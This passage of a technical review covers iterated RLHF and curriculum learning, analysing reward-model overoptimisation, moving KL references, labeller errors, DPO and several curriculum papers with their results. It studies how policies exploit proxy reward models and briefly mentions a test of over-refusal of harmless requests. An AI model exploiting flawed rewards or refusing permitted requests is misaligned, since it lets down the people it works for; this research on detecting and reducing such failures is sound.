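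Christiano and colleagues tried to find informative pairs of clips automatically. They trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Comparisons chosen after seeing the policy

The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived does not apply to repeated rounds, because earlier feedback has already improved the answers that people compare. Those answers can include far more excellent ones than before.

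Suppose the quality of the starting policy's answers follows a normal distribution. An answer three standard deviations above the average appears about once in 740 samples. If training raises the average by two standard deviations without changing the spread, an answer that good appears about once in 6 samples. Labellers can then compare many such answers, and the next reward model can learn what distinguishes the best of them.

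This benefit is smaller if the answers become less varied. If the same training also halves the spread, the answer appears about once in 44 samples. This is still much better than once in 740, but further rounds could reduce the variety more.

### Fresh answers with the same reward model

New rounds change both the reward model and the answers the policy learns from. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed only the answers. An existing reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and they used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. They varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated the answers to match the latest version.

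The table gives results on two tests of general helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline, with all answers from the initial model | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| New copy every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| New copy every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| New copy at every step | 83.1 | 62.8 |

Training on newly generated answers made a large difference even without new human feedback. This result applies to methods such as DPO, which can learn from a fixed set of answers. PPO always trains on recent answers, so Ziegler's offline runs already had this benefit and lacked only new human feedback.

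Training did not require answers from the latest version of the policy. On mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, updating the copy that generates answers only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on a standard test, about the same as the fully online methods and well above the 53.7% for offline training. This supports training in batches, although these batches were much more frequent than weekly updates. In a run of 1,500 steps, a new copy every 10 steps means 150 updates, and collecting human feedback that often would be close to a return to Ziegler's continuous system.

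### Where the next round starts

Restarting every round from the supervised model seems wasteful because it discards the previous policy's training. Wolf and colleagues tested two ways of keeping some of it. One was to continue from the previous policy. The other was to interpolate, which means starting from a weighted average of the network weights with which the last round began and ended:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

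If $\eta$ is 1, the policy simply continues. If it is 0.5, it keeps half of the change from the last round.

Policies initialised from an overoptimised one did not recover, even with a retrained reward model. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy with few alternatives for the new reward model to strengthen.

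Interpolated policies improved steadily on average and did better with the larger reward model, but they did not catch up with policies that restarted. The seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover here either. This may be because the formula, with $\eta$ at 0.5, carries half of a harmful change to the weights into the next round, where it stays until training reverses it.

On this evidence, a team should restart from the supervised model unless it is confident that the previous policy is sound. Stopping each round early would make continuing or interpolating safer. However, restarting means that each round has to repeat the progress of earlier ones before it can go further. Wolf and colleagues think that interpolation might match or overtake restarting after more than four rounds, but they did not test this.

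Engineers must also decide whether to update the reference model, from which the KL penalty measures the policy's distance. Xiong and colleagues always kept the initial policy as the reference, and they mention concurrent work that used the policy from the previous round. Lanchantin and colleagues used both a fixed and an updated reference.

The effect follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose every round reaches its optimum. With a fixed reference, the result depends only on the newest reward model:

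$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_k/\beta}$$

If the previous policy becomes the reference each time, the rewards from all the rounds add up:

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{k-1}\, e^{r_k/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k)/\beta}$$

If the reward model is the same in every round, four rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round with $\beta = 0.025$. Repeatedly moving the reference therefore weakens the penalty. As the number of rounds grows, the policy approaches one that maximises the reward alone. This agrees with Xiong's observation that a moving reference resembles methods without a penalty.

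A moving reference also preserves old mistakes. Suppose the first reward model overrates a bad answer by one point and the second scores it correctly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first round makes the answer about 22,000 times too likely relative to other answers. The second round removes this error if the reference is fixed, but with a moving reference, only a reward model that underrated the answer by one point would cancel it.

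Moving the reference to the previous policy can still help, because the newest comparisons are of that policy's answers. Penalizing distance from it keeps the next policy close to the newest data. This helps most when the previous policy is good and the reward model was trained only on recent comparisons.

Wolf's experiments don't settle which reference is better. Their continued and interpolated policies used a moving reference, but the penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats would deduct just 0.02 points. The policies' starting weights must therefore explain nearly all of the difference in results.

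### The cost of another round

Restarting multiplies the computation needed for reinforcement learning by the number of rounds. Even with Wolf's small models, four rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 for each seed, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours. Pooling the comparisons adds less computation, because training a reward model takes far less than running thousands of PPO steps. Over four rounds of equal size, pooling increases the total data the reward models train on from four batches to ten.

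Labels can cost more than computing when the models are small. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. For large language models the proportions may be very different, and the delay in collecting labels can matter more than their price. A team working in batches has to recruit labellers, check their work and wait for the results before each round of training.

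### Labelling errors

People also make mistakes, which Wolf's simulated labeller did not. Bai's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = 0.9\,\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)) + 0.05$$

Without the adjustment, a wrong label on a pair with a score gap of 12 adds 12 to the training loss, and training may distort the reward model's other scores to reduce that loss. The adjustment limits the loss from such a label to $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.

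This protects the reward model from occasional slips, and more labels will average out random ones, but neither helps with a mistake that most labellers share. Ziegler's summarising model, for example, copied sentences. The researchers kept retraining the reward model during the run, but labellers kept favouring copied text. The researchers partly blamed continuous label collection, which had made quality control too difficult for them to notice the problem in time.

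Experiments with a simulated labeller can't reveal this problem. In Wolf's experiments, the gold model defines quality, so closing the gap between proxy and gold reward counts as complete success. Human labellers can misjudge quality, so a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Repeated rounds could make the bias worse, because the policy gets better at producing whatever labellers overrate.

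### Overoptimisation that remains

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every version of Wolf's experiment. This is partly because the reward model in each round learns from the previous policy's answers, and training then shifts the policy towards answers that nobody has compared.

The loop might in principle reach a point where retraining no longer changes the reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees this under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO doesn't generally satisfy this condition. Under the optimal policy, raising one answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 1.1 if $\beta$ is 1, by 2.7 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 22,000 if $\beta$ is 0.01. This suggests that a stronger KL penalty (a larger $\beta$) should make successive rounds more consistent, but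 also reduce how much each one can improve the policy.

Training that becomes stable over repeated rounds may still teach the model the wrong behaviour if labellers misjudge its answers. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, instead of asking which summary is best. Two labellers who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both faults are real, which makes careless work easier to detect.

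## Curricula: ordering the training data from easy to hard

A curriculum presents training data in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the idea its name in machine learning in 2009, by analogy with schools, where pupils learn to add before they learn algebra. Like iterated RLHF, a curriculum can divide training into stages, but it needs no new feedback between them, because an engineer can reorder comparisons that people have already made.

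In RLHF, a curriculum can order the comparisons that train the reward model, the prompts that the policy answers, or the training objectives. Most published curricula also change which examples the model sees or how often it sees them, so the effect of the order is hard to isolate. Leaving out the hardest examples is simpler than sorting all of them, so a curriculum should also outperform training without those examples.

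### Wrong labels on close pairs

One argument for starting with easy comparisons is that their labels are more reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the better of two answers 55% of the time if its score is 0.2 higher, and 88% of the time if its score is 2 higher. About 45 of every 100 labels therefore favor the worse answer in the close pairs, compared with about 12 in the clear pairs. A reward model that starts with clear pairs can learn roughly what people like before training on the more contradictory labels.

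Close pairs are also harder for AI labellers to judge. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of summaries for which people had recorded how confident they were in their choice. The model agreed with people less often when they had been less confident.

This is an argument for trusting close pairs less, whenever they appear in training. Their place in the order matters more if training makes only one pass through the data, or if the learning rate falls during the run, because late examples then get smaller updates. Close pairs are still worth keeping because, by the $p(1-p)$ rule, a pair with a gap of 0.2 gives about 2.4 times as much information about the size of the gap as a pair with a gap of 2.

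### Groups without a signal

The other argument is for ordering prompts from easy to hard. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a pass-or-fail task when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. With eight attempts per group, this happens 66% of the time at a success rate of 5%, but only 0.8% of the time at 50%. If practice on easier tasks first raises the policy's success rate on a hard task from 5% to 20%, the share of groups with identical rewards falls from 66% to 17%.

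Tasks that are too easy waste just as much computation, since a success rate of 95% also produces a tie 66% of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, therefore skips prompts on which the policy always or never succeeds. *ACPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar filter to train models that answer questions about images. It keeps a prompt only if at least one attempt earns a high reward and not too many do. As the policy improves, harder prompts start to pass the filter and easy ones stop passing, so the filter creates a curriculum without anyone sorting the data.

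ACPO also has a curriculum for updates, using each batch of answers once at the start of training and more often later. If the maximum is four, the number of uses rises by one after each quarter of the run. The policy therefore learns only from recent answers early in training, and from older ones as well later on.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, ACPO averaged 49.9% on seven tests, compared with 47.7% for the better of two versions of DAPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 60.1%, compared with 56.1% for DAPO and 59.2% for another method, PAPO. DAPO also filters out prompts with uniform results, so basic filtering can't explain ACPO's lead over it. ACPO also changes the clip and the reuse of answers, and these results don't separate the effects. Wang and colleagues claim better stability, but these figures measure only accuracy.

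The argument that difficult prompts provide no training signal is weaker for RLHF, because a reward model rarely gives different responses the same score. Difficult prompts therefore produce noisy updates instead of none, and a filter that looks for tied scores would not catch these prompts.

### Four stages for a reward model

Lin and colleagues applied a curriculum to reward model training in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model, rather than people, compares the answers. They measured the difficulty of each pair of answers by its reward distance, the gap between the scores that a large existing reward model gives the two answers, with a smaller gap meaning a harder pair.

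Scoring every pair in this way is expensive, so they built pairs whose difficulty they could predict:

1. In the easiest pairs, the model wrote one answer under instructions to do well and the other under instructions to do badly.
2. The next pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one.
3. The third kind set a deliberately good answer against an ordinary one.
4. The hardest pairs consisted of two ordinary answers, and only these needed a labeller.

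Each kind made up a quarter of the data. The reward model trained on the kinds in this order, and the policy then trained against it with PPO and a KL penalty. GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with the original model's on 1,000 prompts each for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation. The table gives the average share of comparisons that the policy won.

| Data for the reward model | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
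|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ordinary answers only | 83% | 88% | 91% |
| Easiest kind only | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| All four kinds, easy to hard | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| All four kinds, stages in random order | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| All four kinds, hard to easy | 79% | 81% | 89% |

Order clearly mattered here, but the table lacks the most natural comparison, which is ordinary training that mixes all four kinds in every batch. In the run with a random order, the stages still came one after another.

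Apart from difficulty, the last stage may also matter because a network tends to fit its most recent data best. The easy-to-hard run finished on pairs of ordinary answers, which are most like what the policy will write, while the reversed run finished on exaggerated pairs.

Using only ordinary pairs gives a cleaner test of order. Compared with no sorting, sorting them by the reward distance from the reward model being trained raised the average win rate by 4.7 points for Gemma, 2.3 for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. Sorting them with a separate, much larger reward model raised Gemma's win rate by 4 points, lowered Llama's slightly and left Qwen's unchanged. Sorting alone therefore helps less than the full method, and its benefit depends on which reward model is used to measure difficulty.

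Reward models trained on only the easiest kind of pair scored 7 to 9 points lower than those trained on the full curriculum, so dropping all the harder data worked less well than ordering it. Nobody tested dropping just the hardest quarter.

The main comparisons used five runs each. For all nine combinations of model and task, the spread across runs was either smaller with the curriculum than with ordinary pairs or the same. This is only mild evidence of greater stability, because win rates near 100% have less room to vary. Lin and colleagues also say that the curriculum stabilises reinforcement learning. They base this on general knowledge and mathematics scores, which held up better than after ordinary RLAIF, not on KL curves or a count of failed runs.

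### Direct preference optimization

Much of the other evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, derived its loss from the policy that maximises the penalised reward, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x)$$

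where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so $c(x)$ cancels, and the usual loss for a reward model becomes a loss for the policy:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer a twentieth as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 3 and −3, so the implied gap in reward is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance of choosing the preferred answer. Further training would widen the gap.

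DPO has no critic and doesn't sample answers during training, so it avoids failures caused by wrong critic predictions or stale samples, though it can still overoptimise. Experiments with DPO show how data order affects learning from comparisons, but they are weak evidence about crashes in PPO or GRPO.

### Examples too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested whether dropping hard comparisons works as well as sorting them. (This is not the Gao who measured overoptimisation at OpenAI.) They counted a comparison as learned once the policy's implied preference for the better answer rose above about 60% and stayed there. Models learned the same test examples in a similar order across runs with different training data and random seeds, which suggests that difficulty is a property of the examples.

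Checking every example after every update is slow, so they used validation loss instead. They trained a model with DPO on half the data, measured its loss on each example in the other half, then swapped the halves. They did this three times, which produced six models. Ranking the examples by average loss across these models gave nearly the same order as ranking them by when they were learned (correlation above 0.92). The extra training is about three passes through the dataset.

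Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in three ways, with three seeds each. One version used all the data in random order, and another used all of it from easy to hard. The third used only the easiest 50% or 60%, depending on the dataset, in random order. Sorting the data and dropping the hard examples both beat ordinary training, by similar amounts. In the sorted runs, quality declined once training reached the hard examples. They conclude that most of the benefit came from leaving those examples out, and very little from the order.

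The finished method drops the hardest half of the training examples and sorts the rest from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3. Part of the improvement may be due to length, since the method favours longer answers. Corrected for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral-7B and 6.7 for Llama 3.

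Using half the data also halves the number of updates, and DPO with a loose penalty often does best when training stops early. But if the policy had merely moved too far, a lower learning rate should have reduced or delayed the decline, and it did neither.

Wrong labels don't seem to be the main cause either. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of examples did not help, but this shows only that most of those labels were not wrong. If 55% were right, for example, reversing them all would leave only 45% right. A more targeted test reversed only the labels that conflicted with a strong reward model's scores. This raised Mistral's win rate by only 0.6 points, compared with 16.4 for the full method.

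Gao and colleagues argue instead that the hardest examples are beyond the model's ability. In ten runs for each of three model sizes, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model also benefited less from a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than from its own. A sorted dataset may therefore need a new cut-off, and perhaps a new order, for each model.

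These experiments measured quality throughout training, so they can show when a run begins to get worse. Quality declined gradually, which resembles overoptimisation more than reward collapse. The experiments did not test the method with PPO.

### Staged-Competence and its moving reference

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a larger benefit from a curriculum, though theirs changes more than the order of the training data. They used DPO to teach models to refuse harmful requests, starting from versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 whose safety training other developers had removed.

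They did most of their work on the labels before sorting the data. Out of 92,840 existing comparisons, they kept the 10,931 in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. In one of the two source datasets, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe. This filtering makes it unlikely that wrong labels explain much of the benefit from ordering.

To measure difficulty, they had the untrained model answer each prompt and compared the meaning of its answer with the two answers in the dataset:

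$$m = \cos(e_{\text{own}}, e_{\text{safe}}) - \cos(e_{\text{own}}, e_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Each $e$ is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning. The cosine is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same thing. If the model's own answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is easy. A negative margin means the model starts out closer to the unsafe answer.

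Their method, Staged-Competence, then works as follows:

1. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal buckets.
2. Train on the first bucket with DPO, using the starting model as the reference. At step $t$ of $T$, draw only from the easiest fraction $c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,t/T + c_0^2}$ of the bucket, where $c_0 = 0.01$.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference model and the starting point for the next bucket.
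4. Repeat until the last bucket is finished.

The square root makes the pool grow quickly at first and then more slowly. Half of the bucket is available a quarter of the way through a stage, and 71% is available halfway through.

This schedule also changes how often the policy trains on each pair. If batches draw evenly from the available pairs, a pair at position $d$ in the bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, is drawn about $2(1-d)$ times as often as the average pair. The easiest quarter of the bucket supplies 44% of the training examples and the hardest quarter only 6%, so the method comes close to dropping the hardest pairs.

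Moving the reference has a separate effect on update size. At the start of each stage, the policy and the reference are identical, so the implied reward gap is zero for every pair, and every pair produces a full-sized update. As in iterated RLHF, moving the reference also weakens the penalty for diverging from the original model.

Kumar and colleagues compared the full method with versions that had only some of its parts. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on three safety tests that differ from the training data, over three seeds.

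| Method | Order of the data | Reference | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | Fixed | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, shuffled within each | Moving | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, a growing pool in each | Moving | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

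Plain sorting helped all three models, by about 4 points on average. The growing pool reduced harmful answers by almost 10 points on average, mostly because of its large effect on Qwen3. This gain may come partly from leaving out the hardest pairs, since the growing pool shows them so rarely, but no version dropped them entirely to check. In a test with 75% of the data, the researchers removed pairs at random from every bucket, and Staged-Competence still matched or beat standard DPO trained on all the data. The comparison also lacks a version that moved the reference model while training on unsorted data, so the effect of the moving reference alone is unknown.

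The variation between seeds provides some evidence about stability. For Qwen3 on AdvBench, one of the safety tests, the standard deviation across runs was 10.3 points with standard DPO, 2.9 with plain sorting and 4.2 with Staged-Competence. For Llama 3, however, Staged-Competence varied more than standard DPO on all three tests. Plain sorting has an advantage in this comparison because it fixes the order of the examples, which the seed normally determines.

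The models showed signs of overoptimisation too. Kumar and colleagues had to shorten each stage for Yi-1.5 from five passes to four because its answers began to get worse. The full method also lowered all three models' scores on a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

### Adding objectives one at a time

A curriculum can order training objectives instead of examples. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with PPO on 15 objectives, including accuracy, helpfulness and creativity, and used a large language model to score each answer on all of them. STAGE starts with a small set of objectives and adds one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

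This curriculum goes from hard to easy, unlike the others here. An objective counts as hard if its score rises little or fluctuates a lot during a 50-step trial run with all 15 objectives. Creativity and reasoning quality were among the hardest, and helpfulness was among the easiest. The hard objectives get the most training because they are added first and each objective stays in once added.

STAGE adds the next objective when the current rewards are steady. For every active objective, the average reward in the latest batch must be close to the best average of the stage so far, and the sum of the recent shortfalls must be small. If the rewards don't meet both conditions within 100 steps, STAGE adds the next objective anyway.

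The rule is better at detecting falling rewards than finished learning. If the reward rises with every batch, the latest reward is always the highest so far, so it passes the test while the policy is still improving. As printed, the rule would be met even on the first batch of a stage, so the software presumably waits longer than the formula requires.

Within a stage, objectives with lower scores get more weight. Each objective's weight is proportional to $e^{1-r}$, where $r$ is its score from 0 to 1, so no objective can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

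Qwen3-0.6B averaged 44.8 across 16 test scores with STAGE and 39.3 with ordinary PPO on all the objectives at once. Llama 3 averaged 62.9 with STAGE and 57.6 with ordinary PPO. Most of this difference comes from two of the 16 scores, both from a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. Without them, ordinary PPO is slightly ahead on Qwen3 (40.7 to 40.3), and STAGE leads by about one point on Llama 3.

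Keeping the old objectives seems to matter. A method adapted from earlier work, which trained on the objectives one after another without keeping the earlier ones, scored 6.6 on Qwen3, compared with 32.8 for the untrained model. On several yes-or-no tests it scored under 10%, much worse than guessing, which suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers.

There is less evidence for going from hard to easy. Adding the order from the trial run raised the average on Qwen3 from 42.2 to 44.8, but Tong and colleagues did not test the reverse order or a random one with the same controller. All their results come from single runs, so they did not measure how much runs varied. The method reacts to unsteady rewards, but they also did not measure how far rewards dropped when a new objective was introduced. Leaving out the hard objectives would not be an alternative to ordering them, because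 the policy is supposed to meet all 15.

### Sorting with little effect

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Strategic Data Ordering*, found no clear benefit from sorting. They trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The first pass through the examples was in random order. For the second and third passes, they sorted the examples by prompt length, by the model's loss, or by how the model spread its attention over the text.

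Sorting by attention did best overall, but the differences were small. It raised Mistral's average score on six tests by 0.01 to 0.67 points over random order, depending on the dataset and number of passes. On Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, Gemma did slightly better with random order. The effect of sorting by prompt length ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.7 in the same comparisons. The abstract reports a slight improvement, but according to the conclusion, the differences were not significant.

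The difficulty measures may be part of the problem. A short prompt for a difficult proof can be harder than a long prompt for a simple summary. Kim and Lee also say that a prompt is easy if the model concentrates its attention on a few tokens, but their formula gives such prompts a high difficulty score. Unless they sorted in descending order, their most successful curriculum went from hard to easy. The study is also a weak test of ordering because the models had already seen every example in a random first pass. It compares only final scores, so it provides no evidence about stability.

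Strict sorting may also harm training, because a model can forget easy material while it trains on hard material. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), a study of language model training in general, recommends bringing back a mixture of data at intervals. It reports better results from this schedule than from random order or a plain curriculum. Lin and colleagues found that stages with overlapping difficulty did about as well as strictly sorted ones. But when Gao and colleagues added random examples to every batch of a sorted DPO run, quality still fell once training reached the hard examples. Mixing in easier data did not make the hard examples less harmful, so forgetting was probably not the cause.
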